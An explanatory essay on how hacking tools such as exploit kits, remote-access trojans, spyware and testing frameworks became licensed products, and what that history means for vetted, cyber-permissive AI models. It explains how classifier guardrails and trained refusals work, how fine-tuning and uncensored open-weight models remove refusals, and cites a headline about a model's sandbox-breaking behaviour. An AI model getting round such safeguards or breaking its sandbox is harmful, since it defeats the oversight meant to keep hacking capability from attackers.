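# How hacking tools become licensed security products, and what that history means for fine-tuned AI models

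## Hacking tools, their buyers and four kinds of licence

Hacking tools are code that lets someone into a computer system in a way its owner did not intend, or keeps them in control of it afterwards. Criminals write and trade them, and so do companies that sell to police forces, intelligence services and security consultants. Some tools that began among hackers now have lawful sellers. In 2026 these tools were joined by artificial-intelligence models that find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supply the least restricted versions of these models only to customers they have checked. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to license the older tools. How much that experience helps with the newer ones depends on what the tools are, who buys them, and what a licence in this trade permits.

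### Tools and buyers

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make a system do what its owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw, or an exploit for it, that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes an "n-day", which can be exploited only on machines whose owners have not updated them. This follows the working definitions in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), the founding declaration of an effort that Britain and France began in 2024 to curb irresponsible trade in hacking capabilities. An exploit kit is a packaged set of exploits that attacks visitors' devices automatically. *What is an Exploit Kit?*, by the security practitioner Zeltser, describes kits that non-experts can run through a web interface, with commercial support from vendors who compete to offer the newest exploits. Attackers often use a kit to install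 a remote-access trojan (RAT), software that secretly gives someone else control of the computer. Kits became one of the most common ways for criminals to spread RATs, according to *What is an Exploit Kit?*, a guide by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

Commercial spyware does much the same job as a RAT for a different customer. The Pall Mall definition covers commercially available software that gives its user remote access to a computer, without the consent of the person who uses or owns it, in order to take or alter data, record calls or track location. Without the words "commercially available", the definition would also fit a criminal's RAT. A penetration-testing framework may also contain working exploits and remote-control software, but the tester has the owner's permission to attack the system and does so to find its weaknesses. The Pall Mall definitions also reflect the importance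 of consent, excluding security testing from hacking-as-a-service and payments for defensive research from the exploit trade.

Criminals rent the kits and buy the RATs. Companies that want to test themselves buy frameworks, or hire consultants who use them. The end users of spyware and the more expensive exploits are typically law enforcement or intelligence agencies, according to *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025), a notice from the British technology trade body techUK. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion capabilities, which include exploits and hackers-for-hire as well as spyware. In a restricted market, sellers supply only approved classes of buyer. Leakage happens when a tool reaches people it was not meant for. *Prefiguring responsibility*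 (Dwyer, 2025) treats everything from finding flaws to penetration testing as a single market, parts of which states and civil society consider legitimate and parts illegitimate, with grey areas between and within jurisdictions.

### Four permissions with one name

Sellers, officials and customers in this trade use the word "licence" for several permissions, and a person who holds one may lack the others.

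A software licence is a contract under which a program's maker lets a customer use it, usually for a set price and period. The licence does not determine whether the product is lawful, and criminal sellers offer licences too. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, recorded a dark-web advertisement for FraudGPT, a chatbot for fraudsters, that offered one virtual machine per month "on license". Talos tried to buy access and concluded that the seller had no working product.

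An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign destination or person. Many governments draw their lists of controlled items from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary text that 27 countries have signed, gives the fullest recent account of what such a licence should contain. Under the Code, officials should license an export only to a specific end-user and for a defined lawful purpose, after weighing the risks that the tool will be diverted or that the buyer will use it for internal repression. Export licences cover only foreign transfers, so a sale within a country between two of its nationals needs none, however dangerous the tool.

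Some states also license the people who do security work. Singapore has done so since April 2022 for two services, one of which is penetration testing. The law-firm network Rajah & Tann Asia (2022) quotes the official description of penetration testing as a service for "assessing, testing or evaluating" the security of a computer system. The government chose the two services because providers can gain significant access to clients' systems and sensitive information, and because both were already widely used, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022). The scheme is meant to protect clients, who know much less about a provider than the provider does, and to raise standards in the trade. Anyone who sells either service without a licence risks a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.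 The rule covers companies, freelancers, resellers and firms that do the work on another provider's behalf, according to GoBusiness' *Penetration Testing Service Licence*, the government's application page.

After a consultation in September and October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore lengthened the licence from two years to five and made it harder to get. Licensees have until 31 December 2026 to obtain a certificate of their own security, either a national mark or the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. When small firms objected to the burden, the agency promised to study other routes for them but kept the requirement. The agency's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* sets out the new conditions, which concern conduct. Licensees must advertise honestly, take due care, avoid conflicts of interest, obey the Computer Misuse Act, and use what they learn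 about a client's systems only for that client's job. None of the conditions concerns which tools a tester may own. Licensees must still obtain any other licences they need.

Vetted access is the newest of these permissions and the only one that AI developers invented themselves. It works like a licence, though customers do not usually call it one. A developer gives a more capable or less restricted model only to customers it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for qualifying security professionals, while the company's generally available models block most hacking work. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a lower tier, Blue, and a higher one, Red. Its reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is for approved organisations, and the newest specialised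 model requires approval beyond Red.

OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement does not by itself guarantee access, which separates vetted access from an ordinary software licence. Vetted access is closer in form to an export licence, since it names a user and a purpose and forbids passing the product on. But a company grants it, writes the criteria and can change them, and a company's approval does not bind a government. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, including customers it had already vetted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

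One job can require all four permissions. A consultant in Singapore who wants to test a bank's security with an American model needs a Singapore government licence to sell the test, a contract with the model's developer, the developer's approval for reduced refusals, and, if the US restricts exports of the model at the time, an export licence.

### How a permissive model reaches its user

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training sets and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control and let customers send requests. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change.

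Two kinds of safeguard make a model refuse a request. One is in the weights, because developers train their models to decline certain things; Talos uses the word alignment for this training. The other kind, guardrails, works from outside while the model is running. Anthropic described the outer kind when it released Fable 5 in June 2026: classifiers, which are separate AI systems, look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outer safeguards come off without any change to the model. Inner ones do not, and the usual means of removing them is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The result is a fine-tuned derivative, and fine-tuning can give it new skills as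 well as make it more willing. (When the law treats such a model as a new item is a separate matter.)

A user who wants fewer refusals can get them in four ways. The simplest is a wrapper, a service that passes users' requests to someone else's model, often under a new name. The operator does not have the model's weights. If the service refuses less than the original does, the operator has either found a way round the original's safeguards or picked a permissive model to begin with. In the first case, the developer can end the business by closing an account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or proxy their access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a lawful counterpart, in which approved security firms use the models in work for their own clients but do not give those clients access.

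A developer can also offer the same weights with lighter safeguards. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the outer safeguards lifted for approved users, so it is not a derivative. The developer decides how the public and restricted versions differ, and the difference changes over time. By November 2026 both were at version 5.2, and the public model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. OpenAI's rules vary by model. Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, but only Red customers get them on the later GPT‑6.2 models.

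Tuning by the developer goes further because it changes the refusals trained into the weights. OpenAI made GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a cyber-permissive model, by training its general model GPT‑5.6 Sol to refuse fewer security requests and to do certain hacking tasks better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much of a model's refusal behaviour can come from its weights by comparing how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

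| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, outer safeguards removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Retraining produced nearly all of the increase in willingness to comply, and removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference. The test contains only the most sensitive kind of request, so it doesn't show how Blue responds to a defender who wants help with malware analysis. It also doesn't measure skill, which did not rise to match. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits, but the general model did best on a harder exploit test within the standard limit of 300 turns. The general model also wrote better vulnerability reports, so buyers of the specialised model were paying largely for fewer refusals.

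Its successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

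Outsiders can do their own tuning if they start from open weights. Talos gives two examples. Llama 2 Uncensored is a version of a model that Meta published, and anyone can download it and run it at home. WhiteRabbitNeo is an uncensored model (one tuned so that it seldom refuses) whose makers advertise it to security teams, but Talos found it popular among cybercriminals as well. Larger models generally give better results but need more computing power than most people own, which matters less to a well-funded group. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to improve the discovery of zero-days for skilled actors who can fine-tune models or build their own for the purpose. With open weights, as with a leaked exploit, no developer checks the customer or keeps a log, and nobody can withdraw a copy once it is on the user's own machine.

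### The question in three parts

Hacking tools have long moved between criminals, companies and states, and governments have tried to license that movement. Three questions need answering before anyone can apply this history to AI. Do criminal tools become lawful products, and what changes when they do? Do licences restrain the tools afterwards, or do they mainly record who sold them? Do the answers carry over to AI models? The permissive models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell started out in lawful companies, and the evidence that any criminal chatbot has become a lawful product has still to be examined.

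## What makes a hacking tool illegal

Criminal law, not any of the four permissions, determines whether someone may make or sell a hacking tool. It seldom bans code outright. Prosecutors generally have to show what the seller intended or knew, and the best evidence is usually how the seller treated customers. The same program can therefore be legal for one seller to offer and illegal for another.

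### The legal tests

The closest thing to a common standard is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2001 treaty better known as the Budapest Convention. Countries that join agree to punish people who produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or damage to data and systems. The person must act without right and intend the program to be used for one of those offences. The article exempts tools made or sold for other purposes, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

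The word "primarily" in Article 6 was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive design would be almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal could use. The article therefore combines a test of the tool's design with a test of the person's intent.

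In Britain, whether a hacking tool is illegal depends on what its maker or supplier intends or believes. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", including any program or electronic data, however it was designed. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for computer crime. It is also an offence to supply or offer to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A researcher who writes an exploit and fears that others would misuse it commits no offence by writing it, but might by supplying it. The maximum sentence is two years. Since 2015 the section has also covered people who obtain a tool for their own crimes, according to Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse*.

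Selling remote-access tools is not in itself illegal in the United States. Prosecutors have to connect the seller to the customers' break-ins by showing either that the seller aided them or that there was a conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit the crime and a step towards it. Knowing about the crime is usually not enough. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely by knowing what the goods were for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a doctor far more morphine than any practice needed and had encouraged the orders. The Court also reasoned that intent is easier to infer when the goods are dangerous and restricted. On that reasoning, the nature of a hacking tool is evidence of its seller's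 intent.

One American statute comes closer to banning the tool itself. Under 18 U.S.C. 2512, part of the federal wiretap law, it is a crime to make, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the device was designed that way, but not that a customer intercepted anything. The section exempts people under contract with American federal, state or local governments in the normal course of government work, so whether a sale is legal can depend on the buyer.

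### Blackhole

Dmitry Fedotov, known online as Paunch, wrote the Blackhole exploit kit. The journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016) attributed a large percentage of malware infections over several years to the kit. Fedotov rented it out for $500 to $700 a month. He charged another $50 for "crypting", which disguises malicious software from antivirus programs. The Russian security firm Group-IB counted more than 1,000 customers and put his income at $50,000 a month.

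In April 2016, a Moscow court sentenced Fedotov to seven years in a penal colony and six associates to between five and a half and eight years. According to Help Net Security's *Blackhole exploit kit author sentenced*, the court found the group guilty of hacking, fraud and unauthorised access to information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Blackhole's Paunch Sentenced to 7 Years in Russian Penal Colony* described break-ins at bank websites, thefts from businesses and 25 million rubles of damage.

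Fedotov's case is a poor guide to when renting out a kit is a crime on its own, because he belonged to a gang that stole money and the reported verdict concerned the thefts. His marketing and customer service, which we know about from Krebs and Group-IB, would also have made him hard to defend under section 3A, since few lawful customers need to hide software from every antivirus program on a stranger's computer.

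### Two RATs with licences and terms

The American cases against RAT sellers are more informative because the defendants had businesses that at least resembled lawful ones. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, which he described as a remote administration tool, and Net Seal, a program that let software sellers control who could run their products. He said that when customers boasted of using NanoCore illegally, he used Net Seal to cancel their licences. He also pointed out that hackers abused commercial products such as TeamViewer, yet the FBI had not raided their makers.

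Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint was less charitable to Huddleston in KrebsOnSecurity (2017). He marketed NanoCore on Hackforums, a site full of aspiring hackers, and Nixon thought Net Seal's purpose was to stop piracy and make sure sellers got paid. Prosecutors treated the licensing system as part of the crime and alleged that Huddleston had received over 25,000 payments from Net Seal customers. At least a thousand came from Zachary Shames, a student who used Net Seal to distribute a program that records keystrokes. About 3,000 people received the program and used it on 16,000 computers.

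Huddleston first pleaded not guilty, but he changed his plea after prosecutors produced Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers figure out how to break into computers secretly, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). He then admitted that he had "acted with the purpose of furthering" his customers' intrusions, which is the intent an aiding charge requires. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect over 100,000 computers. Huddleston was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

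Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 and also presented it as a legitimate tool, for systems administrators. The facts he admitted are in the *Plea Agreement* (2018) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky:

- **Knowledge.** Grubbs had over 6,000 customers. He knew that many of them were using the program to control computers without their owners' knowledge or permission.
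- **Marketing.** He sold it on his own website and in the "Hacking Tools and Programs" part of Hackforums. The advertising stressed that the program could install itself without notice, record keystrokes, watch victims through their cameras and stop security software from removing it.
- **Support.** Grubbs answered private questions about controlling victims' computers undetected. He also recruited at least nineteen forum members as a "Volunteer Support Team" and monitored their group chat.

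The support team was probably the most damaging fact. It showed that Grubbs knew what buyers wanted and kept helping them, and it gave him people to conspire with. The program's features mattered less, but they weakened his story. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, observed that the program could mine cryptocurrency on an infected machine and attack websites by flooding them with traffic, and it is difficult to see why an administrator would want either feature.

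A software licensing system and a registered company, Luminosity Security Solutions LLC, did not protect Grubbs from prosecution. The plea agreement describes the licensing system as a way to make every user pay. He received 30 months in prison and three years of supervision for conspiracy to access computers unlawfully, conspiracy to launder money, and hiding property before an FBI search. He also forfeited 114 bitcoin, then worth more than $725,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*. The program kept circulating after his arrest. Unit 42 continued to find new samples after his licensing server went down, and suspected that people were using cracked copies.

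### Remcos

Remcos has the same basic functions but a very different legal history. A company called Breaking Security sells it on a public website as software for remote control and surveillance, under terms that forbid illegal use. Criminals have made it one of the more common trojans in phishing campaigns. In 2018 Cisco Talos found that the company also sold a crypter, a keystroke logger and a bulk-mailing program, which together gave buyers most of what they needed to build a network of hijacked computers. The company responded that it cancelled the licences of customers who broke the law.

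Huddleston said the same thing. But nobody appears to have prosecuted the makers of Remcos, so it is unproven that they knew of criminal use or helped criminals, and the tool's legal status is untested. Neither years of open sale nor the number of criminals who use Remcos shows whether selling it is lawful. Criminals also use legitimate products. In 2026 the security firm Forescout tracked a campaign that used 959 web domains and fake greeting-card invitations to install a legitimate remote-management program, already set up to connect to the attackers. If criminal use alone proved guilt, the makers of such programs would be as guilty as Grubbs.

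The missing evidence is private conversations with customers, which led to the convictions of Huddleston and Grubbs. Prosecutors usually get this evidence by seizing computers or making undercover purchases. Outsiders who study only the code and the website cannot see it, so they should be careful about calling a tool of this kind legal or illegal.

### One file, two sellers

Suppose two people sell the same program, which installs silently and gives its user control of a computer. One sells it on a crime forum to anyone who pays, while the other sells it only to penetration testers, after checking their identity and whether their clients have authorized the work.

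In Britain, the forum seller is probably guilty as soon as he posts the offer, even if no buyer attacks anyone, provided a court concludes that he believed criminal use was likely. His choice of forum is good evidence of that belief, though not conclusive. The second seller expects testers to enter systems with permission, which is not an offence, so selling to them is not an offence either.

American prosecutors would need more evidence against the forum seller. If he posts the file, takes the money and never speaks to a customer, he can argue from *Falcone* that he knew about the crimes but did not join them. That argument would be much weaker if he answered even one buyer's question about how to keep the program hidden on a victim's machine, or if he advertised the program for spying through webcams.

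The second seller's position also changes if she learns that a tester has been breaking into companies without permission and renews his licence anyway. She now believes that criminal use is likely. Her vetting procedure does not excuse the renewal, and may make things worse by showing how much she knew. A vetting form that every applicant passes and nobody reads would do little to help her, just as cancelling licences did little to help Huddleston.

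A hacking tool's price, its software licence and its seller's incorporation do not by themselves affect whether it is illegal. A company that reuses a known trojan in a commercial product, as the Chinese firm Cyberspike did, has not committed a crime merely because criminals used the code first.

Section 2512 upsets this neat picture. If the file's design makes it primarily useful for secret interception, the careful seller may be as exposed as the careless one, because good customers are no defence unless they fall within the exemption for government work. A general remote-control program has other uses and would probably escape. A program that does nothing except copy a phone's messages without its owner's knowledge might not. (Export law also starts from what software does, but with a different definition and a different aim.)

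### Does a purpose test chill research?

Security researchers write exploits, take malware apart and publish what they find. Many worry that a prosecutor could mistake their purpose, or that a court could infer criminal intent from the people they associate with. After Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in 2007, some researchers there took their tools offline or moved them abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court addressed part of this worry in 2009, when it refused to hear complaints from a security businessman, a lecturer and a software user. It reasoned that the offence covered only programs written or altered with criminal intent, not every program that could be used for crime.

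American researchers have no equally clear ruling. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped to stop the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty in 2019 over Kronos, a program that steals banking details. *Marcus Hutchins plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code is illegal* (2019), a commentary on the site DataBreaches.net, objected that it was unclear how Kronos differed in law from the keystroke loggers that large companies use in security testing. A plea sets no precedent, so the case gives other authors of such programs little guidance. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had said of Huddleston's case that no precise set of facts marks the point where selling a lawful tool becomes a conspiracy.

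Hutchins's conduct went well beyond security research. According to the *Plea Agreement* (2019) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, he wrote Kronos for a partner who advertised a "Lifetime License" for $3,000, and they agreed to share the profits. He also gave it to a man he knew was breaking into computers. He declined to sell it himself because that was "too risky". Honest researchers don't have to do any of these things, and the judge, who sentenced Hutchins to time served, did not have to decide a hard case about research.

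But one of the two counts was under section 2512, and it listed only three elements: an advertisement, a design primarily useful for secret interception, and reason to know both the design's purpose and that the advertisement would cross state or national borders. It did not require the profits or the criminal friend, so the objection is right about that count, and the exemption for government work does not protect an independent researcher. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute. That policy helps people who probe systems, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not cover the wiretap law.

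Intent tests are still better for most researchers. A law that banned exploit code based on what it can do would cover every penetration-testing framework and the people who write them. The drawback of intent tests is that prosecutors must find out what a seller was thinking, which they can do only when the seller has left a record.

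## What "laundering" means, and how hackers' tools became products

Laundering money means making the proceeds of a crime look like honest income, and the money buys just as much afterwards. Whether the word "laundering" also fits a hacking tool that passes from a disreputable seller to a respectable one depends on how strictly one uses the term and where the tool came from.

### Four changes and one constant

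Laundering a hacking tool means giving a tool of criminal origin or use a lawful seller, label and customers without changing what it can do. In a full case, four things change. The seller changes from a criminal, or a supplier of criminals, to a business that can sign contracts. The label changes from a trojan to a monitoring or testing product. The customers change from people who break the law to police forces or testers who have permission. The visible origin also changes, so a buyer who reads the brochure would not learn who wrote the code or why. A firm that writes a new program is not laundering, even if an earlier trojan did the same job.

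The words "or use" cover only tools that people used mainly for crime before the tools were sold lawfully. Without this limit, the definition would wrongly include ordinary remote-management programs, which criminals also use.

Selling criminal code lawfully is not enough to launder it either. *FrSIRT Puts Exploits up for Sale* (Naraine, 2006) mentions a Dutch security firm, Frame4, that was starting to offer access to thousands of downloadable malware samples. Criminals presumably wrote most of them, and the samples could do as much damage as before. But Frame4 sold them as malware, and their origin was the reason to buy them.

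Laundering hides where a tool came from, and professionalisation is easy to mistake for it. In professionalisation, hackers found or join a firm and bring their skills, but may leave their old tools behind. Greenberg (2014), in *Inside Endgame*, recalls the familiar story of the young hacker who gets caught and then sells the same skills for defence. He describes a chief executive who was trying to do this with a whole company, Endgame, which had built and sold zero-day exploits. In an acquisition, a firm buys an open project and usually keeps the name, which is much of what it is paying for. Dual use requires no transaction, because one tool has served lawful and criminal users from the start. A front changes only the label and hides who the customers are, as when Colton Grubbs sold LuminosityLink through a registered company.

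### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold spyware to governments, and one popular account of its origins sounds much like laundering. In 2001 two Italian students, Alberto Ornaghi and Marco Valleri, released Ettercap, a free program that let users read or alter traffic between two machines on a network. It became one of the best-known tools of its kind. In *The men behind ettercapNG*, Biancuzzi asked them in 2004 whether they had considered that more people probably used it illegally than for study or authorised tests. They said they had, mentioned Nobel and dynamite, and denied responsibility for what users did.

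Then, according to an article in The Verge that the blogger Gruber (2013) quotes, the Milan police called the two programmers and asked for a Windows driver that would let officers listen to a target's Skype calls. In this account, that request turned their small consultancy into one of the first sellers of hacking software to the police.

Other accounts give the company different founders. Gallagher (2012) interviewed the co-founder David Vincenzetti and reports in *Hacking Team* that he and Valeriano Bedeschi started it in 2003 as their fourth company. Kushner (2016) writes in *Fear This Man* that Vincenzetti and two college friends coded the spyware, Remote Control System (RCS), in an underground apartment between 2003 and 2004. When Biancuzzi interviewed Ettercap's developers, Ornaghi and Valleri, in 2004, they were security consultants at two different Milan firms. The interview names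 neither firm, so one may have been Hacking Team, but most likely Ornaghi and Valleri were early recruits and not founders.

Ettercap reads traffic on the network, so encryption can defeat it. RCS sits on the target's own computer or phone and records messages and calls before the device encrypts them, which is what the police needed for Skype. Ettercap brought Hacking Team two capable programmers whom the police had already heard of, but the program itself did not turn into RCS. Ornaghi later told SpiderLabs, a security-research team, that he and his colleagues no longer had time to keep up with Ettercap, which had been dormant for some years.

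Hacking Team received public money from the beginning. Its first client was the Milan branch of the Polizia Postale, the police unit for internet crime. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Vincenzetti pitched RCS to Spain's secret service, which signed a few months later. The Daily Dot reports that much of the firm's early income still came from defensive work. In 2007 two venture-capital funds invested €1.5 million. Privacy International's *Did Hacking Team receive Italian public funding?* reports that the Lombardy region owned one of the funds through its finance agency. By 2011 Vincenzetti claimed about 50 clients in 30 countries and said a medium-sized installation cost roughly €600,000. In 2012 the American Drug Enforcement Administration committed $2.4 million and Sudan's intelligence service paid €960,000. All this happened before Italy required an export licence for such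 software.

Vincenzetti himself has the closest thing to a criminal past. In 1991 he wrote a program for stealing administrators' passwords and boasted on a public forum about how quickly it worked. The Daily Dot does not connect that program to any crime or to RCS, which he and his friends wrote twelve years later to sell to the police. In 2019 new owners renamed the company Memento Labs, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Founder*. The label and seller were new, but the trade press reported the change and nobody was misled about the firm's past.

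### From K-Otik to Zerodium

K-Otik was a French website that publicly posted exploits for known flaws. By March 2006 it had changed its name to FrSIRT, and Naraine called it the go-to place for such code. Microsoft and other software makers disliked it, and critics thought its openness bordered on irresponsible. That month the company closed the public section and announced that it would sell all its exploits by subscription, priced by the number of users.

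This step comes closer to the constant in the definition than anything in Hacking Team's history, because the goods stayed the same while the terms of sale changed. An exploit that had been free now required a contract. But the seller was the same company, and subscribers knew exactly where the collection came from.

Chaouki Bekrar founded VUPEN in 2008. According to a 2012 profile in Forbes, he and his researchers at first helped some software makers fix their flaws. Then two investment firms put in $1.5 million, and Bekrar found that he could earn far more by keeping the flaws secret and selling exploits to governments. Analysts told the magazine that clients paid about $100,000 a year for the right to buy from VUPEN's catalogue, where a single technique often cost much more than that. VUPEN sold each technique to several agencies. Bekrar said he sold only to NATO governments and their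 partners. Vice's *Chaouki Bekrar* records a $14,000 sale to the Canadian military, and by 2014 there were reports that VUPEN had sold exploits to the US National Security Agency.

K-Otik's exploits had made flaws public, including to the companies that could repair them. VUPEN now sold zero-days, which were worth money only while those companies did not know about the flaws.

VUPEN stopped trading in May 2015, and two months later its founders launched Zerodium in Washington. VUPEN had written its own exploits, but Zerodium, which closed in 2025, bought them from outside researchers and published a price list that ran from $5,000 to $1.5 million. An unknown team soon claimed a $1 million bounty for a way to break into the newest iPhone remotely. Buying through a broker hides an exploit's origin, because the government agency deals with a registered company and the public cannot find out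 who discovered the flaw, whether that person has a criminal record, or whether criminals had the exploit first. A broker of this kind would be a sensible place to launder an exploit, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that it happened.

### Metasploit

HD Moore started Metasploit, a framework for writing and running exploits, in 2003, while on the penetration-testing team at a small security firm. Moore writes in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that the team relied on many open-source and "somewhat-underground tools", and that management told him there was no time to build anything better. He built Metasploit for fun instead, at first as a game in which the exploits were weapons and a player scored by installing an agent on the target machines.

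Most public exploits were useless to professionals because they worked only on one exact set-up and came with no explanation of how to adapt them. Metasploit 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits and met with indifference or abuse. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with 19, all rewritten from scratch by Moore and a second developer. Experienced exploit writers still dismissed it as a toy for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they do not understand. This rewriting is the closest these histories come to showing underground code being turned into something respectable. But the project published its work and credited outside contributors for their ideas, which someone laundering code would be unlikely to do.

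Moore also describes a firm that did hide its source. While his team was preparing version 3, a security company he calls "Boondock Corporation" released a commercial exploit tool with a list of exploits almost identical to Metasploit's. It later became clear that the company had worked from Metasploit's modules, though it had not copied them line for line. The shellcode (the small program that an exploit runs on the victim's machine) differed by only a few bytes. The version 2 licence allowed this, but the developers were angry that the company gave nothing back. They hired a lawyer, set up a company to hold their copyrights and wrote a stricter licence, at a total cost of about $3,000. By 2008 Moore was the only core developer left, and he went back to a permissive licence to recruit others.

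In October 2009 Rapid7, which sold software for finding vulnerabilities, bought Metasploit's domains, trademarks and copyrights for an undisclosed price. Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* (2009) reported that Moore became Rapid7's chief security officer, with an initial team of five researchers for the open-source work and commercial products to follow. The framework stayed free. Some contributors were unhappy to be working for a corporation, but others joined. Rapid7 (2014) counted 17 code contributors in 2009 and about 150 in 2014.

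### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike grew out of Raphael Mudge's work with Metasploit and his teaching. In 2010 he released Armitage, a free graphical interface that let several people use Metasploit together. By his own account, reprinted in robscurity's *Raphael Mudge* (2023), he wrote it for exercises such as the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where he volunteered on the attacking side. In 2011 he taught a course in which students put together targeted phishing attacks by hand. According to Cobalt Strike's published history of its training courses, he then used the course as a guide to what Cobalt Strike should automate.

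The product went on sale in 2012 with Armitage inside it. Mudge formed a company, Strategic Cyber LLC, and promised in his launch post that Armitage would always stay open source. The paying customers were security testers. According to the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, Strategic Cyber saw that the software could do harm, so it vetted buyers as well as charging them significant fees. Mudge sold his interest to Fortra in 2020, and Fortra's *Software for Adversary Simulations and Red Team Operations* lists licences from $3,540 when a customer also buys other testing products. Criminals used cracked copies only after the product had lawful customers.

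### How the cases score

The table compares each history with the definition. Boondock and Rapid7 have separate rows because they did very different things with the same code.

| Case | New seller | New label | New customers | Origin hidden | Same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettercap to Hacking Team's RCS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| K-Otik to VUPEN | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Only in the 2006 step |
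| Metasploit to Rapid7 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Metasploit to Boondock | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nearly |
| Armitage to Cobalt Strike | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No, much extended |

"Partly" under sellers means the founder stayed but the company changed. Under customers, it means the new buyers were much like the old users, except that they paid. Zerodium has no row because it dealt in many exploits from many authors, and nobody outside the company can trace any one of them from start to finish.

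Boondock comes closest to laundering by far, but the work it hid came from a lawful open project, so its conduct is more like plagiarism.

### Whether it is the right word

The word "laundering" can still be defended from the victim's point of view, because a lawful seller and a government customer make a tool respectable without making it less harmful. RCS could record keystrokes, switch on a webcam and get past antivirus software, much the same features that Grubbs advertised for LuminosityLink. Grubbs went to prison, while Vincenzetti flew to Washington to meet the FBI. For the Moroccan journalists whose computers RCS infected in 2012, it was no better than a criminal's trojan and may have been worse, since a thief would have had less interest in their sources.

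This is a fair complaint about what the law permits, but it doesn't show that anybody laundered anything. Two programs can do the same job without one being descended from the other. Laundering is a claim about the past of a particular piece of code, and nobody has shown that RCS had a criminal past to hide. The same goes for the other products, whose ancestors came from students, a penetration tester, a volunteer at student competitions and a company that published exploits openly. Outsiders certainly misused some of these tools, and Ettercap's developers admitted as much, but that is dual use rather than laundering. "Commercialisation" is a better word for all four cases.

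The choice of word affects policy. If criminals' code were feeding the licensed market, a government would want sellers to prove where they got their code. That check would have stopped none of these four companies, and officials would have done better to look at who was buying.

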